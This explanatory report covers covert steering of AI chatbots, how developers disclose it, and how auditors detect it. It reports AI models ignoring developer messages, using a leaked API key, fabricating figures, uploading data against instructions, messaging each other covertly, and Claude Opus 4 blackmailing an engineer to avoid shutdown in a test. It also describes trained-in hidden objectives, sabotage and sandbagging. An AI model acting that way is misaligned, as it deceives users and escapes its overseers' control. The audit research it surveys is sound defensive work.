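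The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, accepted that a more patient manipulator could train the bias into the model. It therefore also asked developers to publish their model specs, the documents that describe the values and behaviour they are training for. OpenAI and Anthropic already do this. *AI Transparency*, from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, asks Congress to require the largest developers to publish such a document. The institute cites Meta's leaked internal rules, which allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta removed the passage only after journalists asked about it. It probably would not have written that rule if it had been required to publish its rules.

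A company could still publish one prompt and use another. The AI Futures Project replies that carmakers could lie about emissions and banks about deposits, but most don't, because regulators, investors and customers punish an explicit lie more harshly than silence. Volkswagen did lie about emissions, so the deterrent sometimes fails. But if a company has published its prompt, later secret steering makes that statement false, which gives employees something definite to report and courts something to punish. Breaking such a commitment may also do more damage to trust. In Schweitzer's experiment, people were slower to trust a partner who had lied than one who had silently taken their money, so a developer that publishes a prompt and secretly departs from it may end up less trusted than one that never published anything.

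Claude Fable 5 also showed that a developer can follow its published rules in training and break them while the model runs. Anthropic's constitution says Claude should help as well as it can or be open about where it is holding back. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, from the research organisation Forethought, points out that the hidden safeguard steered Fable 5 in the opposite direction while the constitution stayed the same. A company could use the same methods to favour a government, or apply them only to members of one political party or to a single person, and outsiders would find this very hard to detect. Forethought also worries that once these tools exist, governments will press companies to use them.

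Forethought proposes that a developer's promises about a model should also apply to anything the developer adds when running it. A company could declare that its constitution covers the whole product, or publish a "system spec" that describes how the model and its surrounding software behave together. It would also pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that alter answers to some requests, and to make any disclosures prominent. Forethought admits that such pledges offer rather weak protection until outsiders can verify them.

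Developers have reasons for secrecy. A filter that silently weakens answers is harder to get around than one that visibly refuses, because a competitor has to check the quality of every reply. Competitors can also copy a published prompt, and some rules contain dangerous information, such as a list of bomb-making techniques that the model must never mention.

The AI Futures Project would let a company redact a dangerous passage if it said what the passage covered and why readers should trust the redaction, for example because outside experts had checked it. The America First Policy Institute would protect trade secrets when companies report security incidents. These exceptions seem reasonable, because a company can tell users that its chatbot favours its own products without publishing the exact instruction.

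Hiding a filter can make it harder to evade, but that justifies hiding how the filter works more than hiding that it exists. Anthropic's own choices suggest that secrecy was convenient rather than essential. Fable 5's safeguards on biology and cybersecurity were visible from the start, although someone seeking a weapon has at least as much reason to reword a refused request as a rival AI developer does. Anthropic then made the hidden safeguard visible within a day.

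### A line in a 319-page document

Whether Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard depends on what disclosure is meant to achieve. The passage in the system card let outsiders scrutinise the policy and press Anthropic to change it, but it did much less to help customers decide how far to rely on an answer. Few people read a 319-page document before using a chatbot, and even those who did couldn't tell when a reply had been weakened. Customers who had read only the constitution would have expected Claude to tell them when it was holding back.

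Anthropic publicly disclosed the policy but hid the steering from the people it affected. Forethought thinks companies should announce such interventions prominently, "not in a previously-unknown section of a model card". Users now see a notice when Fable 5 routes a question to another model. This meets Forethought's standard because the notice appears when they are deciding whether to rely on the answer.

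Anthropic also got little credit for disclosing the safeguard. Most people who heard about it probably heard from critics, so it looked to them like something the company had hidden, although Anthropic had published it first.

### When the developer finds the problem

Researchers call it "stealing thunder" when wrongdoers reveal their own misconduct before anyone else does. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 201 Canadian students. The students read about Brian Wallace, a fictional politician who campaigned against corruption but whose team had accepted money from a banned donor. Some learned this from an oversight committee and others from Brian. In two further versions, Brian also explained either why he was confessing or how his team had found the donation. He returned the money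 in every version. The students rated him from 1 to 9.

| How students learned of the donation | Trustworthy | Credible | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the committee | 3.76 | 4.34 | 4.66 |
| From Brian | 4.75 | 4.90 | 5.40 |
| From Brian, who said why he was confessing | 5.63 | 5.75 | 6.24 |
| From Brian, who said how his team found it | 5.73 | 5.66 | 6.08 |

Confessing raised Brian's trustworthiness rating by about one point, and giving either explanation raised it by nearly another point. Giving both explanations was no better than giving one.

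Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues then pooled this experiment with five others, some about a negligent doctor, covering 1,573 students in all. They included experiments that had not produced significant results on their own, which avoids the bias towards striking findings in much of the research on scandals. Confessing rather than being exposed correlated with higher ratings of the wrongdoer's trustworthiness (0.13), credibility (0.09) and expertise (0.08), on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A correlation of 0.13 means that who broke the news explained less than 2% of the variation in trustworthiness ratings.

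The paper also gives a correlation of 0.13 for the benefit of adding an explanation. This is probably an error, because the test statistic is about half as large as the one for confession, which would imply a correlation of about 0.07. Explanations had a smaller effect on credibility and none on expertise in the pooled data.

The experiments show that confession is better than exposure, but they don't measure how much trust it saves, because participants didn't rate Brian before the scandal. His misconduct also looked fairly accidental. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues expect that explaining a confession would still help after deliberate wrongdoing, but they didn't test this. A developer that had steered its model on purpose could explain why it was confessing, but it couldn't plausibly explain how it discovered the steering, since it had chosen to do it.

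Research on companies suggests that the benefit of self-disclosure depends on reputation. In *Softening the Blow* (2013), self-disclosure considerably reduced the harm from bad news for some companies but made no difference for those with a good reputation. Few Americans trust tech leaders, so AI developers may be among the companies that would benefit. But *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that self-disclosure worked when readers were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. A confession published hours before a newspaper's investigation may look like public relations, which could make it less effective.

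Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues cite earlier research in which people found confessions more credible when the wrongdoing was unlikely to come out otherwise. Users can rarely detect steering from a chatbot's answers, so a developer that admits to it should get more credit than one that admits to something journalists were about to report.

### OpenAI's reporting framework

OpenAI made the most detailed commitment of this kind in September 2026, after outsiders embarrassed it. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described how OpenAI's agents had written to outside websites, including roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the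 episode, and promised rules for reporting such behaviour. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* said people should expect more meltdowns if the company wanted a standard for reporting them.

The rules appeared on 16 September in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with reports of six incidents. Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, noted that all six involved unreleased research models or training runs:

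- A model wrote unauthorised instructions into summaries of its own work, including directions to ignore its developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.
- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol added instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data.
- A model looking for companies' earnings searched public code for exposed API keys (passwords that programs use) and used one. It still couldn't find the figures, so it made them up.
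- Models uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting sites without asking the user.
- Models in separate training runs used an internal software store as a message board to exchange requests and answers.
- Agents working together uploaded a workbook to public hosting sites, despite instructions to use only local files.

Under OpenAI's framework, any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then review it. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, generally those involving other organisations, will take longer. OpenAI may publish an early notice about these, but legal and security obligations can delay the details. Employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose can appeal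 to senior leadership.

The deadlines are useful because without them a company can keep investigating until nobody is interested. But the cases most likely to harm outsiders have no fixed deadline, so the framework might not have produced a prompt account of the wiki episode, which involved other people's websites. OpenAI was slow to disclose incidents before the framework. It described the six reports as covering behaviour observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October, about eleven months before publication.

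The reaction was partly about security. Fried and Sabin wrote that many experts thought basic security controls could have prevented many such incidents. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, accepted some of this criticism, blaming both the company's controls and the fact that models had improved faster than it expected. Chen said the company was disclosing voluntarily because the industry had no explicit standards. It is unknown whether the disclosures raised or lowered trust in OpenAI.

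OpenAI wrote that decisions about AI should draw on evidence that people outside the companies "can examine for themselves", but OpenAI currently decides which incidents those people learn about. The Institute for Law & AI argues for mandatory reporting because companies may be reluctant to disclose serious events that governments and the public need to know about. OpenAI has also said that voluntary commitments are not enough and called for clear national rules on reporting incidents.

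The framework also leaves out hidden steering, because it covers only models that act against their developer's wishes. If OpenAI had adopted a safeguard like Fable 5's, the model would have been working as intended, and there would have been no misalignment to report. With a simple change to the framework, employees could flag undisclosed interventions through the same process, but they would be reporting decisions that senior leaders might have approved, and those leaders would also hear the appeals.

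### After someone else reveals it

Once a journalist or user exposes the steering, the company has to decide whether to admit fault. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) studied this choice by asking participants to assess an applicant for an accounting job. Participants watched a filmed interview and heard that the applicant had filed an incorrect tax return for a client in a previous job. Some heard that the applicant hadn't known the tax rules well enough, and others that the applicant had done it deliberately to please the client. The applicant then either apologised or denied responsibility.

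In research by Kurt Dirks and colleagues, an apology restored more trust than a denial when the accusation was incompetence, but a denial worked better when it was dishonesty. An apology admits wrongdoing and implies that the person will do better. People readily believe that an accountant can learn the tax rules, so the promise outweighs the admission. They are less ready to believe that a cheat has reformed. Dirks explained in WashU's *Removing the shadow of suspicion* that people give a dishonest act more weight than any later repentance. A denial leaves them in doubt about whether the act happened.

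That advantage disappears if the denial turns out to be false. In a second experiment, participants later received evidence about whether the applicant was guilty. They trusted the applicant more after an apology than after a denial if the evidence pointed to guilt, and more after a denial if it pointed to innocence. A guilty company that denies an accusation therefore risks losing more trust than if it had apologized, should proof emerge.

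Declining to comment doesn't avoid the loss of trust. Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007), in *Silence Speaks Volumes*, tested responses that neither confirmed nor denied an accusation. When the accusation was of dishonesty, these responses worked about as badly as an apology because they left the question of guilt unanswered. When it was of incompetence, they worked about as badly as a denial because they promised no improvement. A company that doesn't know what happened should probably accept this loss of trust and say that it is investigating, since a hasty denial could turn out to be false.

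Companies accused of steering rarely deny everything, often because someone has already published the instruction. They admit that it existed but deny that they intended it, as xAI did with Grok and WhatsApp did when it blamed a bug. People who believe such an explanation see carelessness, for which an apology works well. In a follow-up published in 2006, Kim's team found that after dishonesty, an apology that put some of the blame on outside influences also restored more trust than one that accepted all of it. Blaming someone else may therefore limit the damage in the first few days.

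Blaming someone else may work less well for a company than for a job applicant. An applicant can plausibly blame pressure from a boss, but a company's employees are not an outside influence on it, and customers rely on the company to supervise them. The explanation is also more likely to fail if the company blames an employee who can dispute it.

When a bug really is the cause, a company can make its explanation more convincing by publishing the instruction, the dates it was active, the number of answers affected and the names of the teams that could approve it. The company should also explain what people are angry about, which WhatsApp did not do when it described its bug.

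Anthropic took the opposite approach with Fable 5 and apologised for a deliberate decision. Kim's results suggest that apologising restores trust poorly after dishonesty, but Anthropic could not credibly deny a policy it had published. It also ended the secrecy immediately, whereas the job applicant in Kim's study could offer only words. Nathan Lambert's mixed response to the change is roughly what one would expect from the research.

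Kim's results should not encourage guilty companies to lie. The experiments measured how much people trusted the applicant, not whether the applicant deserved it. A guilty company whose denial is believed keeps the trust of people who would withdraw it if they knew the truth.

### Costs of disclosure

Disclosure can also make the underlying behaviour worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), participants guessed the value of coins in a jar they had seen only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar closely gave them suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high.

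Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when their incentive was secret and $24 when participants knew about it. Participants discounted the disclosed advice, but not enough to cancel the extra exaggeration. Disclosure therefore raised their average guess from about $17 to $18, which left the advisers better off and the participants worse off.

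Cain and colleagues suggest that the advisers may have exaggerated because they felt a warning entitled them to be less honest and because they expected participants to discount their suggestions. A developer that adds a line saying "answers may favour our partners" could likewise treat it as permission to steer harder. Users may not protect themselves even when warned. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, labelling sponsored books did not significantly reduce the chatbot's ability to sell them.

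Other experiments have found that disclosure helps, particularly when advisers face penalties or people get feedback on the advice. Cain and Banker (2020) reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that these results often come from experiments that make the adviser's lying unrealistically obvious. Real disclosures are usually vaguer. If they are right, a notice that Anthropic has handed a question to a weaker model should be much more useful than a general warning about commercial interests, because the user knows what happened and can go elsewhere.

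The coin advisers also had no say in how they were paid. In later experiments, advisers could refuse the conflict of interest, and more did so when they had to disclose it. Developers are closer to this second group, since they choose whether to steer. A disclosure rule may help mainly by making a company abandon an instruction it would be embarrassed to publish. Cain and colleagues' result is a reason for caution about relying on disclosure when the company intends to keep steering.

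Honesty can also lower trust directly. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported 13 experiments in which people trusted others less after they admitted using AI in their work. Students, for example, trusted a professor about 16% less when they learned that AI had helped with the grading. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the use of AI. Using AI is not misconduct in itself, and we can learn little from a professor's admission about how people would judge an AI developer. But the results resemble the research on stealing thunder, in which a confession does less damage than exposure, although people in these experiments trusted others most when the use of AI stayed secret.

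This gives companies a reason to stay quiet. Let D be the trust a company would lose by confessing, E the trust it would lose if someone else exposed it, and p the chance of exposure. A company that cares only about its reputation will confess if

D < pE.

If confessing would lower trust by 6 points and being exposed would lower it by 10, confessing reduces the expected loss only when the chance of exposure is above 60%. Experiments on "stealing thunder", which means disclosing damaging information before someone else does, show that confession lowers trust less than exposure does, but confessing still increases the expected loss when exposure is unlikely enough. A developer that steers its model through training and leaves few traces that outsiders can see might reasonably put the chance of exposure far below 60%.

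Whether disclosure reduces the loss of trust also depends on what competitors disclose. In May 2025, Anthropic published the results of a safety test with a fictional scenario, in which Claude Opus 4 often threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, reported a backlash on social media, where some people said the results made users distrust both the model and the company. Goldman worried that other companies would disclose less to avoid a similar backlash. OpenAI had already released GPT-4.1 without a system card, and Google had published the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late. If only one developer reports its failures, the public may conclude that the others have none. Compulsory reporting would reduce this disadvantage by letting people compare failures across companies.

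### When a fall in trust is the better outcome

Disclosing hidden steering can help users even when it lowers their trust in the developer. Suppose a developer secretly makes its chatbot recommend a partner's insurance policies. If it admits this after a month, it loses some trust, but customers start comparing prices. Keeping the secret for two years would keep its trust ratings higher during that time, while customers continued to buy policies that may not suit them. A poll taken a week after the admission would therefore make disclosure look like the worse choice.

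Disclosure by the developer is also better for users because they can complain while the steering is still easy to change. If the system card had not disclosed Fable 5's hidden safeguard, it might have lasted for months instead of a day.

O'Neill's argument implies that the fall in trust is useful only if people distrust the right things. Developers can help by saying which subjects the steering affected and which it didn't, although people who have just learned of a deception have little reason to believe the company when it says a subject was unaffected.

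## Whether audits can find hidden steering

An outside auditor could check a developer's account of which subjects it steered the model on, but only if the developer gives the auditor enough access. In a black-box audit, the auditor sends questions and reads the replies, as any customer can. This shows how the model answers those questions, but rarely why it answers that way.

System prompts are the easiest to audit because they are written in plain language. Anyone who read Grok's instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump could see its purpose. Training data and the guidelines for raters can show what a developer rewarded, though the volume of text is enormous. An auditor who has the model's weights can run it privately and record its internal activity as it answers.

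Even access to the weights and training data may not be enough to find hidden steering. Anthropic applied Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard while the model was running, so an auditor who studied only the weights would have missed it. To find it from the inside, an auditor would have had to inspect the software around the model, including the classifiers, steering vectors and added instructions. Auditors also need proof that the system they inspect is the one the public uses.

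### A search for a planted objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes a 2025 test in which Samuel Marks and other researchers at Anthropic planted an objective in a version of Claude for auditors to find. Developers often train a model with a reward model, a second model that scores the first model's answers. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the researchers taught Claude that reward models have 52 biases, all of them invented, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes whether or not it belonged. They trained Claude to exploit these biases for high scores, and then to conceal this when asked.

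Four teams tried to find the objective without knowing what it was. Three had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model messages and failed despite extensive efforts. Marks said such audits take a team a few days, whereas building the model had taken months.

Auditors sometimes uncovered the objective by making the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model had learned to hide the objective when writing as the assistant, but not when imitating a user. Teams also used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. The United Nations University's *The Looming Threat of AI Misalignment and Hidden Objectives* reports that these tools helped auditors find revealing training documents, in some cases after searching the text by meaning had failed.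 In other cases the search worked about as well.

The winning teams had both the weights and the data, so the exercise can't show how much each helped. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes their success mostly to the data. Later in 2025, Anthropic gave the same task to AI agents, which needed both kinds of tool to do well. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The researchers had used this exercise to develop the agents, so the agents may succeed less often on an unfamiliar model.

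Auditors would get less help from a real developer that was hiding its steering. Marks's team gave the auditors data that included documents describing the biases, whereas such a developer would choose which files to hand over and could leave out those that revealed the steering.

### Fifty-six models with secrets

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader test than a single planted objective. It consists of 56 models built from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Several resemble things a developer might want, such as subtle self-promotion, opposition to AI regulation or a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess.

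The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. In all 13 set-ups it could chat with the model and set its system prompt, and in 12 of them it also had an extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times per set-up, and an investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a steering vector meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |
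| Chat, plus records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus starting the model's reply for it, with a helper model writing many prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus making the model write the user's message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus having the model continue raw text, with the same help | 58.0% |

Tools that examined internal activity did worse overall than the three best set-ups, which used only inputs and outputs. The honesty vector made models admit to misconduct they had not committed, and the agent followed the false leads. But some internal tools helped with particular models. In one model, the agent found opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder.

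This seems to contradict the Marks exercise, in which the team without internal access lost. But none of AuditBench's set-ups included the training data, which may have been the winning teams' main advantage. The best black-box tools also need control over the raw text the model receives, which an ordinary chat window doesn't offer. The 35.5% for chat alone is therefore the fairest estimate of what an outsider could do, and it is generous because the agent had ten guesses.

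Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The researchers had trained the hardest group on example conversations, then given it the stronger training against confession. On this group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Developers normally fine-tune on examples of good answers, so results for this group may better indicate how well audits would find deliberate steering. The agent was Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a more capable one would probably do better.

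Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behavior, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a model without one. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included such models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or answering unhelpfully, and mixed them with two versions that had no such training. A researcher working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly within two hours.

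On its own, the automated auditor flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but lost that evidence when it averaged over thousands of them. The researcher found it by reading the most suspicious conversations. This was an easy test, because the saboteurs had no training in hiding their behaviour and some stated their goal outright. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a harder exercise in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Deliberate underperformance is closer to the weakened help in Fable 5.

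An auditor who can retrain a copy of the model can also test how readily it learns a suspected behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained models on blatant examples of such a behaviour while letting only a small share of the trainable weights change. A model that already had the behaviour in some hidden context learned to show it openly with less training than a model without it.

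Kane and colleagues tried the method on Qwen3.6, an open-weight model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. Changing 5% of the trainable weights produced 64% as much of this behaviour as changing all of them. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an earlier search had found in Qwen3.6. The auditor has to guess the behaviour but not what triggers it. They have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

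### Watching for changes from outside

Outsiders can also monitor a model over time without the developer's help. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a statistical test to detect shifts in a model's ideological stance. It works as follows:

1. The auditor writes a few open-ended questions on a sensitive subject, asks each one many times and stores the answers.
2. Later, the auditor asks the same questions again.
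3. A program converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. It averages the lists in each batch and measures how far apart the two averages are.
4. The program then shuffles the old and new answers to each question together and splits them at random, many times over. If fewer than 5% of the random splits produce a gap as large as the real one, it reports a change.

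Kröger and Barkett tested this by adding biased instructions to system prompts. When the instructions gave the model a religious outlook, the test detected 73 of 77 changes in each of two OpenAI models and 76 of 77 in Claude Sonnet 4. Other instructions made the model believe a conspiracy theory without mentioning it. The test's questions were about politics in general, but it still missed at most one of these 62 changes in each model. When Kröger and Barkett altered Grok 4's published prompt to favour conservative Christianity, the test detected all 37 changes, and it raised no false alarms in 13 comparisons where the prompt stayed the same.

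The method needs a record of the model's answers from before the steering began, so it cannot detect bias that a developer introduced before release. Kröger and Barkett tested it only on edits to system prompts. Earlier work had found that even a typing error in a prompt could trigger an alarm. Even if the developer changed nothing, a daily check on one subject with a 5% threshold would produce about 18 false alarms a year by chance.

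Cheaper monitors check for any change in a model, whatever the subject. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 services from 10 providers over more than four months, which identified 37 suspected changes. The checks used the probabilities that some providers report for the next fragment of text. When the researchers asked providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only the model's text and costs a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method of that kind.

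Journalists could use these monitors to decide when to start asking questions. The monitors can't distinguish a software update from propaganda, and they would probably miss steering that applies only to subjects their test questions don't cover.

### Rare steering and false alarms

Suppose a developer steers 0.03% of answers, the share of traffic that Anthropic gave for Fable 5's hidden safeguard in the passage Willison quoted. If an auditor sends n questions drawn at random from ordinary use, the chance of missing the steering every time is 0.9997ⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting it at least once, that has to fall to 5%:

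n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9997 ≈ 10,000.

An auditor could afford to send 10,000 questions, but would then have to recognise perhaps one weakened answer among them. The calculation also assumes that the auditor's questions resemble real traffic. Anthropic expected the affected requests to come from very few organisations, so a general set of test questions might include no requests of that kind. An auditor who suspects a particular subject needs far fewer questions. If half of all questions about training language models trigger the safeguard, asking five would give a 97% chance of triggering it at least once.

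*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that black-box audits can miss a loyalty that a model shows only in narrow circumstances, and that checking the training data worked better.

Steered answers are hard to identify because honest answers are much more common. Suppose a developer steers 1% of answers, and a detector flags 90% of those but also 5% of honest ones. Out of 10,000 answers, the detector would correctly flag 90 of the 100 steered ones and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 90 of its 585 flags, or about 15%, would be correct.

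Real detectors have done worse than this. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) asked ten AI models to judge whether answers contained manipulation, such as covert product promotion or political bias. Half of the answers contained manipulation, and it was deliberately obvious. The last column of the table applies the same arithmetic to three of these models, assuming that a developer steers 1% of answers.

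| Judge, not told what to look for | Manipulated answers caught | Honest answers flagged | Share of alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 48% | 3% | 14% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 19% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 98% | 66% | 1% |

By this measure, o3 was the best of the ten judges, but it missed half of the manipulation. Telling GPT-4.1 which kind of manipulation to look for cut its false alarm rate from 19% to 10% and raised its detection rate to 88%. Even then, only about 8% of its alarms would be correct. These judges date from 2025 and newer models may be better, but steering in a real product would be subtler.

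A second check helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If another detector with the same error rates examined the 585 flagged answers, it would again flag 81 steered answers and about 25 honest ones, so roughly three quarters of the answers flagged twice would be steered. But two AI judges may well make the same mistakes, in which case a second check adds little.

An auditor can also show that steering exists without identifying every steered answer. In the example, the detector would flag 5.85% of the steered model's answers and 5% of an honest model's. With about 11,000 answers from each, an auditor would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting that difference. But the auditor needs an honest version of the model for comparison, which usually only the developer can supply. The closest substitute available to an outside auditor is to change one detail in a question, as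 Betley and colleagues did with company names, and see whether the answers change.

### Whether the public gets the model that passed

A developer could switch off its steering for an auditor's account, or for questions that look like tests, just as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently in emissions tests. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured how well automated audits of coding models pass for real use. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tools and code raised the average realism score from 4.6% to 32.8%. The models' rate of cheating did not change significantly, so the artificial tests had not missed much cheating in that case. A developer that wanted to recognise an auditor could still easily spot most of these tests.

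Providers can also substitute a different model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains why customers struggle to detect this when they see only text, especially if the provider switches models at random or avoids switching during known tests. *API-TAIL* (2026) offers a test to detect providers that replace the model on only some requests. It counts how many answers would be unusual for the advertised model, after allowing for differences in how honest providers run it. The tester has to run the advertised model for comparison, so outsiders can use the test only if the weights are public.

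The developer of a closed model would have to supply proof. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a system in which the provider publishes a hash of the model, a short digital fingerprint that would change if the weights did. The provider then records some of the model's calculations for every answer, and auditors check a random selection. The records take up only about a kilobyte per fragment of text.

Proving every answer mathematically takes much more computing time. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) say it takes hundreds of seconds per question for models with billions of weights. They propose checking a small sample of the calculations instead. As currently built, the proof system in *Sable* (2026) would reveal a closed model's weights, so it suits only open models.

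Secure hardware may be more practical. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area and sign a statement of exactly what they loaded. *Attestable Audits* (2025) uses such chips to give users a certificate linking an answer to the model that produced it and to that model's audit results. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a version in which the weights stay secret but anyone can read the code that runs them. Users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

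A fingerprint of Fable 5's main weights would have been the same with or without the hidden safeguard. To rule out that kind of steering, the certificate must also cover the full text that the model receives, any added weights or vectors, and the software that decides when to use them.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that records a fine-tuning run so that a client can have selected steps repeated and compared with the record. If developers kept such records of their own training, an auditor could check that the data it received had produced the model, and so depend less on which files the developer chose to hand over.

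### The access each kind of steering requires

| Where the steering is | What the auditor needs to see | What outsiders can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The full prompt and its history of edits | Detect a change, if they were already monitoring |
| Training | The training data and rating guidelines, plus the weights or permission to retrain a copy | Find biases that appear often, but miss many rare ones |
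| Steering vectors or added weights | The software that runs the model, and answers with the additions switched on and off | Very little, if the developer applies them to few requests |
| Classifiers that redirect or weaken answers | The rules, and a log of when they took effect | Test suspected subjects, or look for signs of another model |

Logs would be especially useful for finding rare steering. Without them, an auditor needs to ask about 10,000 random questions to trigger Fable 5's safeguard once, while a log of the classifier's decisions would list every time the safeguard took effect. Customers might reasonably object to an auditor reading their conversations, but the auditor could learn a lot from counts of these cases by subject and type of customer, without seeing the text.

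If a developer refuses all of this access, outsiders can still catch steering that is frequent, starts suddenly or concerns a subject they already suspect. A clean result from a black-box audit is weak evidence against steering that is rare or present from the start.

Auditors can't tell hidden steering from an unintended bias through technical access alone, because the two could look much the same in the weights. They also need the instructions, rating guidelines and internal messages in which someone asked for the behaviour.

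## Whether outside audits win back trust

Outside audits protect people only if people's trust in an audit depends on how well it was done. An auditor with access to the prompts, logs and internal messages may report that a developer is not secretly steering its model, but customers can't repeat the work, so they have to decide whether to believe the auditor. They might trust a careless audit because the auditing firm is famous, or dismiss a careful one because the developer paid for it.

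### When the client pays

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when it approved Enron's accounts. Enron chose the firm and, in 2000, paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. In February 2001, Andersen partners discussed whether to drop Enron because it was risky, noted that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and kept it as a client. The next month, Enron complained about an Andersen accounting expert who had objected to its methods, and Andersen took him off the Enron work.

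Arthur Andersen's reputation should have protected Enron's investors, because Enron's fees were well under 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue and the firm had more than two thousand other public-company clients to lose. But the partner who ran the Enron audit had far more at stake in that one account than the firm did. Investors couldn't see this pressure, and they trusted the bad audits and went on buying the shares, which peaked at about $90 in August 2000.

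An AI auditor could face the same pressure. There are only a few large developers, so each would be a very valuable client.

### Changing who pays

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants that could pollute heavily have had to hire an outside auditor every year since 1996. The auditor measures air and water pollution on three visits and reports to the state regulator. The regulator certified auditors every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and could decertify a firm that filed false reports. These safeguards were strong on paper, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

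Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants. Half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work. Plants that hired their own auditors paid about 24,000.
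- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also had the colleges repeat some readings at plants under the old system, to compare the auditors' reports with actual pollution levels. The table shows how many readings for particulates, an air pollutant, fell just below the legal limit (between 75% and 100% of it).

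| | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

Auditors hired by the plants reported only 7% of plants above the limit for particulates, while repeat readings showed 59% above it. Many auditors seem to have made up figures low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The four changes cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

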